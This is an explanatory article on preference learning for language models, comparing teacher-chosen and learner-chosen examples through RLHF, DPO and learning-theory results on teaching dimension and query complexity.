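# Teacher-chosen versus learner-chosen examples in preference learning

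## Who chooses the examples when a model learns preferences

In preference learning, a machine learning model learns what people want from the choices they make between options. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a language model that merely continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. People say which of two answers to the same request is better, and training then makes answers like the better one more likely. Developers rely on comparisons partly because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

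Labels cost money, and nobody can label every pair of answers to every request, so the comparisons the model learns from have to be chosen. The model in training, another model, or a person who already has the desired behaviour in mind can choose them, or they can be picked at random.

### The parts of a comparison

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the preferred response. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. The prompt asked who the South African president was. One model's response was "Jacob Zuma". Another model's response gave the name Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second response.

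The prompt, the responses and the preference judgment in a training example can each come from a different source. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews documents that five companies published about six families of language models. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI mostly used prompts that customers had typed into its own service. Its models generated four to nine responses to each prompt, and contractors ranked them, which yielded 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. In 2022, Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the prompts themselves and then chose between two responses from the model. Meta did much the same for Llama 2 and collected about 1.4 million comparisons. In one training stage of Alibaba's Qwen 2, a model that scores responses, rather than a person, picked the best and worst of several. Most of the detail comes from the early projects, and newer documentation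 gives little information about where the data come from.

When a prompt has more than two candidate responses, someone or something also has to choose which two to compare. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 language models answer each prompt, which gives 435 possible pairs. The model in training selects one pair, and a large language model, rather than a person, labels it.

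Generating the candidate responses is already a way of choosing the examples. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine two groups of users who write that they are struggling with a loss. One group wants a reply that affirms their faith, and the other wants a secular one. If no comparison includes the spiritual reply because the model hardly ever produces it, the labels can't record that some users would have preferred it. Across 21 language models, a set of four independently sampled responses included one that expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Telling a single model to write four responses with diverse values at once raised the figure to 60%.

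### From comparisons to a trained model

Learning from comparisons requires an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. Every response to a prompt has a hidden reward r, and the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, people choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so comparisons can show only the differences between rewards, not their absolute level. The basic model also treats all annotators as interchangeable, even though they differ. Some variants that Liu and colleagues review multiply the gap by a number for each annotator, so that the probabilities for an unreliable annotator's choices move closer to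 50%.

A reward model is a network that learns these rewards. Developers often build it from a language model by replacing the output layer with one that produces a single number. Training then minimises a loss, the average of −log P(preferred response beats the other) over the comparisons. When the model's rewards for two responses differ by 1, a label that agrees with its ranking has a loss of 0.31 and a label that contradicts it has a loss of 1.31, so surprising labels change the model more. In a second stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

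Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the best language model under that penalised objective also determines the reward:

r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here π(y) is the probability of response y under the model in training, π_ref(y) is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the last term cancels and the language model can replace the reward model in the loss. If β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other, the implied reward difference is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance of preference. Each update raises the probability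 of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a DPO step leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response appears in no comparison. The theorem is an idealisation, since in a real network all responses share parameters and their probabilities move together. But no label steers the probability of a response that was never compared, so the choice of examples matters a great deal.

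Preference data are on-policy if the current version of the model being trained generated the responses being compared, and off-policy, or static, if the responses came from other models or an earlier version. The original DPO recipe samples responses from the starting model, collects labels once and trains on that fixed set, so the data become less on-policy with every update.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice ...?*, found that whether on-policy data, sampled from the model being trained, works better than static data depends on the model. They measured how often a model's answers beat reference answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. On-policy data improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 9.5 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for static data. The weaker Zephyr-7B gained only 5.6 points from on-policy data and 12.7 from static data. After one round on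 static data, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from on-policy data and only 3.0 from more static data. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model early in training needs more variety than its own samples offer and later benefits from their quality. This explanation is plausible, though the labels in these experiments came from another model, not from people.

### Five ways to choose

The target is what the learner (the model in training) is meant to learn. In much of the theory it is a classification rule, and in RLHF it is a reward function or a way of behaving. The arrangements below differ in who picks the examples, whether that party has the target, and whether the choice can respond to the learner's current state.

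Under random selection, a fixed procedure draws the examples without regard to the target or the learner. A typical procedure samples prompts from a log and pairs two responses at random.

In active learning, the learner chooses the queries, which are the examples sent to a labeller. It can base that choice only on past answers and its current estimates. For comparisons, Liu and colleagues show that a query yields more information when the two responses differ strongly in the features that the reward depends on, and when p(1 − p) is large, where p is the predicted chance that one response wins. That product is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.05 when p is 95%. Even odds alone are not enough, because two nearly identical responses also produce them. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes the aim as finding a query that the model is uncertain about but a person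 can answer clearly. Anthropic's researchers did partly the opposite in 2022, when they discarded comparisons in which the crowdworker had expressed only the weakest degree of preference. Many of those were presumably close to even odds.

In machine teaching, the learner trains on examples chosen by a teacher who knows the target, instead of choosing its own. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) defines the problem as finding, for a given target and learning algorithm, the training set that brings the learner close enough to the target with the least teaching effort. In the basic version, the teacher prepares the whole set in advance. The target's teaching dimension is the size of the smallest set that uniquely identifies it.

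The teacher needs to understand the learner as well as the target. Zhu and colleagues describe a simple case in which the learner fits a line through the origin, with a penalty that shrinks the slope towards zero. If the target slope and the penalty weight are both 1, the example (1, 1) lies on the target line but produces a slope of only 1/2, so the teacher has to show (1, 2) instead, which produces a slope of exactly 1. If the teacher assumes a weight of 1 but it is really 2, (1, 2) produces a slope of 2/3.

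An adaptive teacher can correct the learner's mistakes along the way. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) defines an adaptive teacher as one who observes the learner's current hypothesis before choosing each example. A non-adaptive teacher knows only the starting hypothesis and gets no feedback. A teacher who can't inspect the learner directly can test it on a new case and look at the prediction.

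In mixed-initiative training, the teacher and the learner can both choose examples. *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* (Suh, Zhu and Amershi, 2016) analyses a simple version in which the teacher may first supply a limited number of labelled examples. Starting from any examples provided, the learner then chooses the rest by active learning, and the teacher only answers its queries.

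| Arrangement | Who picks | Who has the target | Do the choices use the learner's current state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | A fixed random procedure | The labeller, who only answers | No |
| Active learning | The learner | The labeller, who only answers | Yes |
| Machine teaching with a fixed set | The teacher, in advance | The teacher | No, only the learning algorithm and the starting point |
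| Adaptive teaching | The teacher, step by step | The teacher | Yes |
| Mixed initiative | Teacher and learner | The teacher | The learner's choices do; the teacher's may |

A teacher can have the target to a greater or lesser degree. No one can write down the reward function that a good assistant should follow, but that does not rule out teaching. Zhu and colleagues note that a teacher may know exactly how the finished model should behave without being able to express it as parameters. Their example is a person who wants to extract certain information from web pages and can point to highly representative cases but could not write the program. A teacher does need to be able to come up with revealing examples. Many people who can tell which of two answers is better cannot do that, so they are good at labelling but not at teaching.

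### Borderline cases

Annotators who write their own prompts are only partly like teachers, because the model supplies the responses. The resemblance also depends on what they are trying to do. An annotator who types whatever comes to mind contributes a sample of their own interests, which is closer to random selection than to teaching. Anthropic's red-teaming workers were more like adaptive teachers, because they were trying to draw harmful replies out of the model and could see each reply before writing the next message. However, they did not see the scores of the reward model that would learn from their labels, so they adapted their messages to the language model rather than to the model they were training.

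In active learning, the learner's estimates decide which pair of responses goes to the labeller. On-policy sampling lacks this step. The responses come from the learner and change as it changes, but no rule favours informative pairs. In Qwen 2's procedure, the reward model chose the pair and its scores also determined which response won, so no query went to a labeller. The reward model thus acted as a teacher for the language model in training, scoring fresh responses at every round, but it approximated the target only as well as its own training allowed.

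The answer can also depend on which model is learning. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the reward model selects the pairs and then trains on them, which is active learning. Melikidze and colleagues also use the finished dataset to train a language model with DPO, but the language model had no part in selecting the pairs.

Suh and colleagues describe the human in active learning as a "labeling oracle", who gives the right answers to questions the learner picks. Someone in this role is not a teacher, however well they understand the target. They can influence the result through their labels, but they cannot introduce a case that the learner never selects.

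When a second model writes the questions, its role depends on how it chooses them. If it generates prompts without regard to the learner, it is only a source for random selection. If it has no target of its own and writes prompts where the learner is most uncertain, the process is active learning, with the second model doing the writing. If it works from a specification of the desired behaviour and chooses prompts that will bring the learner closer to it, it is a teacher. Zhu and colleagues allow both humans and machines to be teachers or learners, so the definitions do not depend on whether the teacher is a person.

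*Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) introduced the learning-theory term "preference-based teaching", in which "preference" refers to the learner's ranking of hypotheses, not to what people prefer. The teacher and learner share this ranking, and when several hypotheses fit the examples, the learner adopts the one that ranks highest. Suppose the target is an interval from 0 to some number *a* below 1, and the learner ranks shorter intervals above longer ones. A single positive example at *a* is then enough, because the shortest interval that contains *a* ends there. Without the ranking, no finite set of examples would identify the target.

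### What to compare

The most obvious way to compare teacher-chosen and learner-chosen examples is to count the labels each needs to reach a given accuracy. Researchers can work out a good deal about this count from theory, but Suh and colleagues warn that it does not account for differences in the effort of coming up with training items. Inventing a revealing example may take a person much longer than answering a query.

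The two approaches also differ in how they can be exploited. Whoever picks the examples can steer the result, and Zhu and colleagues treat the deliberate poisoning of training data as machine teaching by a hostile teacher. In one of their examples, an attacker who understands how a spam filter updates itself sends it emails designed to make it let certain spam through. Letting the learner choose removes that vulnerability but creates others, because errors in the learner's own estimates then determine which questions a person is asked.

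The remaining measure is coverage of rare cases. If a kind of request has never come up in training, the learner's estimates may give no sign of it, and active learning can end up searching more or less at random until it finds a first example. A teacher who knows about the case can supply one immediately. But teachers overlook cases too, and a case that neither the teacher nor the learner brings up will be missing from the data.

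## How few examples a teacher needs and how many questions a learner needs

Learning theorists usually count examples for a simplified learner. It starts with a list of hypotheses, one of which is the target. Each hypothesis is a rule that labels every possible example positive or negative. The version space is the set of hypotheses that agree with all the labelled examples so far. New examples can only shrink it, and the learner has succeeded when only the target is left. An example can be anything with two possible labels, including a comparison between two responses.

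A teaching set is a set of labelled examples that rules out every hypothesis except the target, and the size of the smallest one is the target's teaching dimension. Goldman and Kearns's *On the Complexity of Teaching* defines the teaching dimension of a class of hypotheses as the largest teaching dimension of any target in the class. A teaching set works for any learner that chooses a hypothesis consistent with the data, however it chooses.

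*On Polynomial Time Constructions of Minimum Height Decision Tree* (Bshouty and Makhoul, 2018) treats an active learner as a decision tree. Each fork is a query, each branch is an answer and each leaf is a hypothesis. The query complexity is the height of the shortest such tree, which is the number of queries the best learner needs in the worst case. With n hypotheses, it is at least log₂ n, because q yes-or-no answers can separate at most 2^q hypotheses. It is at most n − 1, because a sensible query rules out at least one hypothesis whatever the answer.

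### A threshold on a line

The standard example is a line from 0 to 1 on which every point below some threshold is white and every other point is black. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) uses it to compare three ways of choosing examples. Suppose the learner always guesses the midpoint between the highest white point and the lowest black point it has seen, and its guess must be within 0.001 of the threshold.

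With n random examples, the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and bringing it down to 0.001 takes about 500 examples. An active learner can bisect the interval by asking about 0.5, then about 0.25 if the answer is black, and so on. Nine queries leave an interval of length 1/512, whose midpoint is at most 1/1024 from the threshold. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples, a white point just below it and a black point just above it.

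To reach an error of one in a million, the bisecting learner needs 19 queries, while the teacher still needs two examples. Zhu writes that the active learner "still needs to explore the boundary, while a teacher can guide."

Liu and Zhu (2015) point out in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* that no finite set of examples can identify a threshold exactly on a continuous line, because an interval of possible thresholds always remains. The teaching dimension is therefore infinite. On the integers from 1 to 10, there are only eleven possible thresholds, and two examples are enough. To teach that the positives start at 9, the teacher shows that 8 is negative and 9 is positive. A learner using bisection needs up to four queries to find the threshold.

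### Why a learner's queries can't beat the best teaching set

The teaching dimension is never larger than the query complexity. If an active learner can identify every target in a class with at most q queries, the queries it makes for any one target, together with their answers, form a teaching set for that target. If another hypothesis in the class agreed with all of those answers, the learner would ask the same questions and reach the same conclusion whichever of the two was the target. It would then be wrong about one of them, which contradicts the assumption that it identifies every target. A teacher could therefore provide those same examples at the start, and may know of a smaller set.

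Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) conclude in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* that no active learner can learn faster than one given the best possible teaching set. A particular teacher can still easily do worse than an active learner, for instance by showing ten white points far below the threshold.

### One positive point among many

On the threshold problem, the learner's disadvantage is modest because it grows only with the logarithm of the precision. The disadvantage can be far larger when there are n points and n hypotheses, each of which makes exactly one point positive and the rest negative. A teacher needs only one example, the positive point with its label. The learner cannot bisect, because a negative answer rules out only the queried point's hypothesis. In the worst case, every answer is negative until one candidate is left, so the learner needs 999 queries for 1,000 points.

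Richer classes often contain this one, although it looks artificial. Cakmak and Thomaz consider conjunctions of six yes-or-no features, such as "feature 1 is present and feature 4 is absent". Each feature can be required, forbidden or irrelevant, so there are 3⁶ = 729 rules on 64 possible examples. A teacher can start with two positive examples that differ in every irrelevant feature, which shows that none of those features matters. For each relevant feature, the teacher then changes only that feature in a positive example to make a negative one, which shows that the feature matters. If every feature is relevant, one positive example is enough to start with, so no rule needs more than seven examples. By a standard formula, 96 random examples are enough for a 95% chance of at most 10% error.

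An active learner needs 63 queries to separate the 64 rules that use all six features, because each rule is positive on exactly one example, as in the one-positive-point problem. Cakmak and Thomaz give only a range of 10 to 64 queries for an active learner and describe the lower end as close to what a teacher achieves, but the learner cannot achieve that lower end.

The same thing happens with straight-line boundaries in two dimensions. In an example of Sanjoy Dasgupta's that Cakmak and Thomaz reproduce, the data lie on a circle, and either all of them are positive or all are positive except those in one thin slice. If each slice holds a thousandth of the data, a learner has to query about half of the 1,000 disjoint slices to have an even chance of finding the negative one. Active learning is then no better than random sampling, up to a constant factor. A teacher can identify the slice with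 a single negative example. Intervals on a line pose a similar problem for the learner.

### A bound that needs a different dimension

*Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* (Wang, Singla and Chen, 2021) credits Steve Hanneke with proving that the query complexity is at most log|H| times the teaching dimension, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. The one-positive-point class is a counterexample. With 1,000 points, the formula gives a limit of about 10 queries, but the learner needs 999. A learner can therefore need far more queries than a teacher needs examples, which the formula would rule out. Wang and colleagues use the formula to show that a teacher's help can save an active learner many queries, and the mistake does little damage to that argument because the possible saving is larger than they suggest.

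The correct bound uses the extended teaching dimension. The ordinary teaching dimension considers only labellings that some hypothesis in the class produces, while the extended version considers every possible labelling of the points. Each labelling has a smallest set of points on which at most one hypothesis agrees with it. The extended teaching dimension is the size of that set for the labelling that needs the largest one.

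In the one-positive-point class, the worst labelling makes every point negative. No hypothesis produces this labelling, so it does not count towards the ordinary teaching dimension. But it takes n − 1 points to leave at most one hypothesis that fits, so the extended teaching dimension is n − 1. An unlucky active learner sees this same run of negative answers. For thresholds, any labelling of the integers has a place where negative changes to positive, has a positive below a negative, or is all one label. In each case, one or two points leave at most one threshold that fits, so the extended teaching dimension is 2.

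Hegedüs (1995), in *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning*, established the relation for a learner that asks for the labels of individual points:

extended teaching dimension ≤ query complexity ≤ extended teaching dimension × log₂|H|

The lower bound follows from the earlier proof. When the learner's queries are answered according to the worst-case labelling, the learner can't stop as long as two hypotheses agree with the answers, because either could be the target.

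For the upper bound, the learner can label each point the way most hypotheses in its version space do. This majority labelling may match no hypothesis, but there is a set of points, no larger than the extended teaching dimension, on which at most one hypothesis agrees with it. The learner queries those points. If every answer matches the majority, the search is over. If some answer contradicts the majority, at least half of the version space is eliminated, and the learner starts again with the rest. It can halve the version space at most log₂|H| times.

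| Class of hypotheses | Number of hypotheses | Teaching dimension | Extended teaching dimension | Query complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the integers 1 to 1,000 | 1,001 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Exactly one of 1,000 points is positive | 1,000 | 1 | 999 | 999 |
| At most one of 1,000 points is positive | 1,001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Conjunctions of six features | 729 | 7 | 63 | 63 |

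The upper bound can be tightened by a factor of roughly half the log₂ of the extended teaching dimension. Bshouty and Makhoul cite Mikhail Moshkov's example of classes for which the bound cannot be improved further, except by constant factors.

A similar result holds for learners that can also propose a complete hypothesis and receive either a yes or a counterexample. Hellerstein and colleagues (1996), in *How many queries are needed to learn?*, characterise the classes that such a learner can identify with a reasonable number of queries. Arias, Feigelson and colleagues (2006), in *Polynomial Certificates for Propositional Classes*, restate the bound in terms of certificates, which are sets of points that prove a labelling lies outside the class. The number of queries the learner needs is at least the certificate size and at most that size times the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

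The number of questions depends heavily on what the learner may propose. In the one-positive-point class, a learner allowed to propose "every point is negative" would receive the positive point as its counterexample and finish in one step. The theorem rules this out by restricting proposals to hypotheses in the class. *Bounds in query learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2020) replaces the logarithm with the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner that predicts labels one at a time. This version also covers some infinite classes.

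Real learners rarely need to identify the target exactly. *Teaching Dimension and the Complexity of Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2007) adapted the extended teaching dimension to learners that need only a low error rate on a given distribution of data. Several other measures of the difficulty of active learning appeared around the same time. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) proved that almost all of them have the same worst-case value, which it calls the star number. This is the largest number of points for which some hypothesis has, for each point, a rival that disagrees with it at that point and agrees with it at all the others. When the star number is high, a learner may have to rule out many rivals one by one. It is 2 for thresholds and n − 1 for the one-positive-point class.

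### What the teacher's advantage assumes

Zhu describes the teacher in this theory as "almost omnipotent". The teacher knows the target, the learner's hypotheses and how the learner responds to any training set. The classical results also assume that the target is one of the learner's hypotheses and that every label is correct.

A teacher needs few examples mainly because they already know the target. Someone who can say whether any given point is white or black, but doesn't know where the threshold is, has to bisect the line to find the two ideal examples. This takes about nine judgements for a precision of 0.001, even though the learner then sees only two examples. In the one-positive-point class, the same person may have to inspect 999 points before teaching with one. The theory's count includes only the examples that reach the learner, not the teacher's own search.

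A confident but mistaken teacher does more harm. If the teacher believes the threshold is at 0.55 when it is at 0.50, and labels the two examples accordingly, a consistent learner's threshold will be off by 0.05, with no sign of the error. A bisecting learner would avoid this error if its labeller judged each point correctly.

Even a teacher who knows the correct hypothesis has to find the fewest examples that together rule out all the wrong ones. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Wang and colleagues note that a teacher who always picks the example that eliminates the most remaining hypotheses stays within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. Finding the fewest queries is similarly hard for a learner. Bshouty and Makhoul show that always splitting the remaining hypotheses as evenly as possible takes at most ln|H| times the optimal number of queries, where |H| is the number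 of hypotheses, and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor unless P = NP.

If the target isn't among the learner's hypotheses, neither teaching nor asking questions can lead the learner to it. Zhu suggests aiming for the closest hypothesis instead, and a teacher can still help with that. Suppose that points above 0.8 are black and the rest are white, except for a stray black patch from 0.45 to 0.55, and that the learner considers only thresholds. A bisecting learner first asks about 0.5, gets the answer "black", and never asks about a point above 0.5. It converges on 0.45 and mislabels a quarter of the line. A teacher who shows one point close to 0.8 on each side leads the learner to the best threshold, which mislabels only the patch. Both labels are correct, but the teacher has to know which correctly labeled examples to leave out. There is no such remedy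 in the one-positive-point class if all the points are negative. After 999 negative answers, the active learner concludes that the last point must be positive.

Wrong labels hurt both the teacher and the learner, but usually the learner more. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the teacher's two threshold examples are both right 81% of the time, while all nine answers in the learner's bisecting search are right only 39% of the time. A single wrong answer in that search can permanently exclude the true threshold. Repeating each label and taking the majority reduces these errors. With three copies of each example, or six labels, the teacher's two majority labels are both right 94% of the time. The learner needs five copies of each query, or 45 labels, to reach 93%.

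This calculation assumes that errors are equally common everywhere. But when people compare similar things, they make the most errors near the boundary, where the teacher's two ideal examples lie. If the labels there are close to random, the learner gets almost no information from the two examples. The teacher can avoid this problem by writing the labels too, rather than sending the examples to labellers.

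Noise also changes how active learning compares with random sampling. Hanneke and Yang note that without noise, active learning helps enormously for some classes but gives no benefit in the worst case for many others. They then study a standard noise model that limits how much of the data can have nearly random labels. Except at extreme settings of this model, active learning eventually needs fewer labels than random sampling for every class of finite VC dimension. (The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible way.) When the noise is heavy, all classes with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of labels. Presumably the learner then uses most of its labels to ask again about uncertain points, so the difficulty of finding the right region matters less.

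### When the learner ranks its hypotheses

The classical teaching dimension assumes that the teacher knows very little about how the learner chooses, so the examples have to work for any learner that picks a hypothesis consistent with them. This can make teaching look harder than it is. For example, adding a hypothesis that makes every point negative to the one-positive-point class raises the teaching dimension from 1 to 1,000. To teach that hypothesis, the teacher has to show all 1,000 points, because any point left out could be the positive one.

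Most people would assume that nothing is positive until they saw a positive example. In preference-based teaching, a learner with this default ranks "all negative" above the other hypotheses. It needs no examples to learn that every point is negative, and one positive example to learn any other target. The teacher now only has to rule out the rivals that the learner doesn't rank below the target. The preference-based teaching dimension is the number of examples that the hardest target needs under the best possible ranking, which is 1 here.

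Recursive teaching derives a ranking of the hypotheses from the class itself. It first removes the hypotheses that take the fewest examples to distinguish from all others in the class. It then does the same with those that remain, and repeats until none is left. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples needed at any stage, for the best such sequence. In the enlarged class, the hypotheses with one positive point are removed first and need one example each. "All negative" is then the only hypothesis left, so it needs no examples.

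Gao and colleagues prove that the recursive and preference-based dimensions are equal for every finite class, but they can differ greatly for infinite ones. Each interval from 0 to *a* takes one example to teach when the learner favours shorter intervals. The recursive dimension of this class is infinite, because no interval can be taught first with finitely many examples. The recursive dimension is also infinite for half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary, though six examples are enough under a suitable ranking in any number of dimensions.

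Such savings could come from cheating. A teacher and a learner could number the hypotheses in advance and agree that showing point 17 means "hypothesis 17", whatever its label. One example would then always be enough, but the learner would be decoding a message instead of learning from evidence. A test by Goldman and Mathias, which Gao and colleagues adopt, rules this out. It requires a learner that reaches a hypothesis from some examples to keep it after seeing any further examples that agree with it. The numbering scheme fails this test because a second true example would change the message. A ranking passes because further true examples may eliminate more rivals but never the target, and no surviving rival ranks above it.

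Researchers don't agree on a definition of collusion, though, and different definitions give different dimensions. Simon and Telle (2026) establish a hierarchy of inequalities among several of these dimensions in *Matching based Parameters*.

The ranking has to be fixed before the target is chosen, since otherwise the learner could put the target first. A fixed ranking therefore helps only if the class has some structure. If the hypotheses include every possible labelling of n points, teaching the lowest-ranked one still takes n examples, because they have to rule out all the others. The teacher also has to know the ranking. If the learner actually prefers longer intervals, a positive example at *a* leaves it with an interval that reaches almost to 1.

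### Learners that minimise a loss

Modern models adjust numerical parameters to minimise a loss, usually with a penalty on large parameters, and arrive at one answer rather than a list of surviving hypotheses. Liu and Zhu extended the teaching dimension to linear models trained this way. In their version, the teacher looks for the smallest training set for which the target parameters are the unique minimum.

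Ridge regression fits a linear function under a squared penalty. If the function passes through the origin, one example is enough to teach it in any number of dimensions. For a target parameter vector θ and penalty weight λ, the teacher can use θ as the input and ‖θ‖² + λ as the output, where ‖θ‖² is the squared length of θ. With a single parameter and θ = λ = 1, this is the example (1, 2) that Zhu and colleagues use. If the function has a free constant term, two examples are enough.

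Classifiers can need more examples, because a single example has only a limited effect on their parameters. Teaching a support vector machine without a constant term its exact parameters takes λ‖θ‖² examples, rounded up, which is five if λ = 0.5 and ‖θ‖² = 10. Logistic regression takes λ‖θ‖² divided by about 0.28, or 18 for the same values. But multiplying all the parameters by a positive number doesn't move the decision boundary, so a teacher who cares only about the boundary can teach either model with one example, or two if there is a constant term.

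These numbers are so small partly because each example counts as one, however much information it contains. An input equal to the target vector contains one number for each model parameter, so a single example can give the learner a million numbers if the model has a million parameters. Liu and Zhu let the teacher construct any input, and they leave aside teachers who must choose from a fixed pool. A pool of real cases may contain nothing close to the ideal example.

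In Zhu's framework, the teacher minimises the sum of the learner's remaining error and the effort of teaching. The classical teaching dimension is a special case in which each example takes the same small effort. In one of Zhu's examples, a learner who starts out undecided has to choose between two overlapping bell curves, one centred at −1/4 and the other at 1/4. The target is the left-hand curve, and the teacher may show any value between −1 and 1. The best choice is to show −1 repeatedly. If each example takes 0.1 units of effort, measured on the same scale as the error, two copies are optimal, and they raise the learner's probability for the correct curve from 50% to 88%. If each example takes 0.5 units or more, the teacher does best to show no examples.

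## Teaching and asking with pairwise comparisons

In preference learning, the hypotheses are reward functions. In the simplest kind, each response y has features φ(y), such as accuracy and clarity, and its reward is the weighted sum w · φ(y). The learner knows the features and has to find the weights w.

Reward models built from language models also compute a response's score as a weighted sum. Liu and colleagues describe it as a sum over features, the numbers that the network computes to summarize each response. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA has 4,096 of them. Training usually adjusts the features along with the weights, though, so results for fixed features apply to these models only approximately.

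### Cutting the space of weights

Let x = φ(A) − φ(B) be the difference between the features of two responses. A labeller with weights w who makes no errors prefers A exactly when w · x is positive. The weight vectors that satisfy this condition lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, perpendicular to x, so each label rules out the weight vectors on the other side. Multiplying w by any positive number changes no label, so error-free comparisons can reveal only the direction of w.

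Suppose there are two features, accuracy and clarity, and both have positive weights. The direction of w is then an angle between 0° (only accuracy matters) and 90° (only clarity matters), which the learner has to find to within 1°. To test whether the angle is above α, the learner can ask the labeller to compare two responses, one a unit clearer and the other tan α units more accurate. If the labeller prefers the clearer one, the angle is above α.

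Suppose the true angle is 30°, which makes a unit of clarity worth 0.58 units of accuracy. A bisecting learner asks about 45°, 22.5°, 33.8°, 28.1°, 30.9° and 29.5°. These six queries leave a range 1.4° wide, whose midpoint is at most 0.7° from the true angle. After only five queries, the error could be as large as 1.4°. A teacher needs only two comparisons, at 29° and 31°, which show that a unit of clarity is worth more than 0.55 units of accuracy but less than 0.60. Every angle consistent with both comparisons is within 1° of the true one.

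With d features, a teacher needs d comparisons to determine the target weights as precisely as it likes. With fewer, the weights could still move without limit in some direction. A learner that chooses its own comparisons has to narrow down d − 1 independent angles, and each answer can at best halve the remaining volume of possible weights. For 4,096 positive weights and a precision of 1°, it therefore needs at least about five times as many comparisons as the teacher.

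The teacher's advantage can be larger when the goal is to learn a ranking. In *Average-case Complexity of Teaching Convex Polytopes via Halfspace Queries*, Kumar, Singla and colleagues (2020) consider n items with known positions in a d-dimensional space. A person has an ideal point in that space and prefers whichever item is closer to it, so each comparison shows which side of the boundary midway between the two items the ideal point is on. If every possible ranking is equally likely, the teacher needs a number of comparisons proportional to d on average, while an active learner needs a number proportional to d log n.

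Their formulas give exact numbers for 100 items in a plane. The 4,950 possible comparisons divide the plane into about 12.1 million regions, each with its own ranking. The average region has just under four sides, so a teacher needs about four comparisons on average. An active learner needs at least 23.5 on average, since 2^23.5 is about 12 million. If the comparisons arrive in random order, a learner needs about 4,000 of them on average to be sure of a four-sided region, because it must see all four comparisons that bound the region.

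These savings depend on the geometry. If any ranking of the 100 items is possible, the teacher has to show all 99 pairs of neighbours, because the learner couldn't otherwise tell whether two neighbours had been swapped. A learner who chooses the comparisons needs at least 525 in the worst case. Even in the geometric version, if many boundary lines surround one small region, the teacher has to show every one of them to identify it. Kumar and colleagues prove that in the worst case teacher and learner both need a number of half-space queries proportional to the number of boundaries.

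### When the answers are noisy

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people answer the two comparisons that teach the angle in the accuracy-and-clarity example almost at random. Suppose the difference between two responses points in the same direction as w, and their reward gap is 3. People then choose the better one 95% of the time. If the responses differ just as much but the comparison is 1° from the boundary, the gap is 3 × sin 1°, or about 0.05, and people choose the better one 51.3% of the time.

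If p is the chance of a correct label, the number of labels needed for a 95% chance that the majority is right is roughly

n ≈ 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

For p = 0.513 this is about 3,950 labels for each of the teacher's two comparisons. The bisecting learner's first query, at 45°, is 15° from the target. People answer it correctly 68% of the time, so about 17 labels are enough. But the learner's last query is only half a degree from the target and would take about 18,000. The number of comparisons, two for the teacher and six for the learner, is therefore a poor guide to how many labels each needs.

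The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but a person asked 4,000 times may make the same mistake every time. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) gives a general lower bound on the number of such repeated queries, but the bound as stated is negative whenever the required confidence exceeds the labeller's accuracy, so it rules nothing out in that case.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, exaggerating both differences makes the comparison easier. If one response's advantage in clarity and the other's advantage in accuracy both grow tenfold, the boundary stays where it was but the gap grows to 0.52. The model then predicts that people choose correctly 63% of the time and that about 39 labels are enough. But people may not find it any easier to weigh a large loss of accuracy against a large gain in clarity, and a language model may never produce such a pair.

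### Which comparisons are informative

A majority vote wastes information, because the share of people who choose A also indicates how far the comparison is from the boundary. Fisher information measures how much a label reveals when the learner uses it fully. Let y be 1 if the labeller prefers A and 0 otherwise, and let p be the predicted chance that y is 1. The log-likelihood of the label is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

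Under the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, p is the logistic function of w · x. Differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to w gives (y − p)x, the difference between the label and the prediction, multiplied by x. Differentiating again and reversing the sign gives the Fisher information:

I(x) = p(1 − p) x xᵀ

A query is therefore informative when the odds are near even and the options' features differ greatly. The matrix x xᵀ also limits that information to the component of the weight vector along x. Information from independent labels adds up, and the inverse of the total approximates the covariance of the estimated weights.

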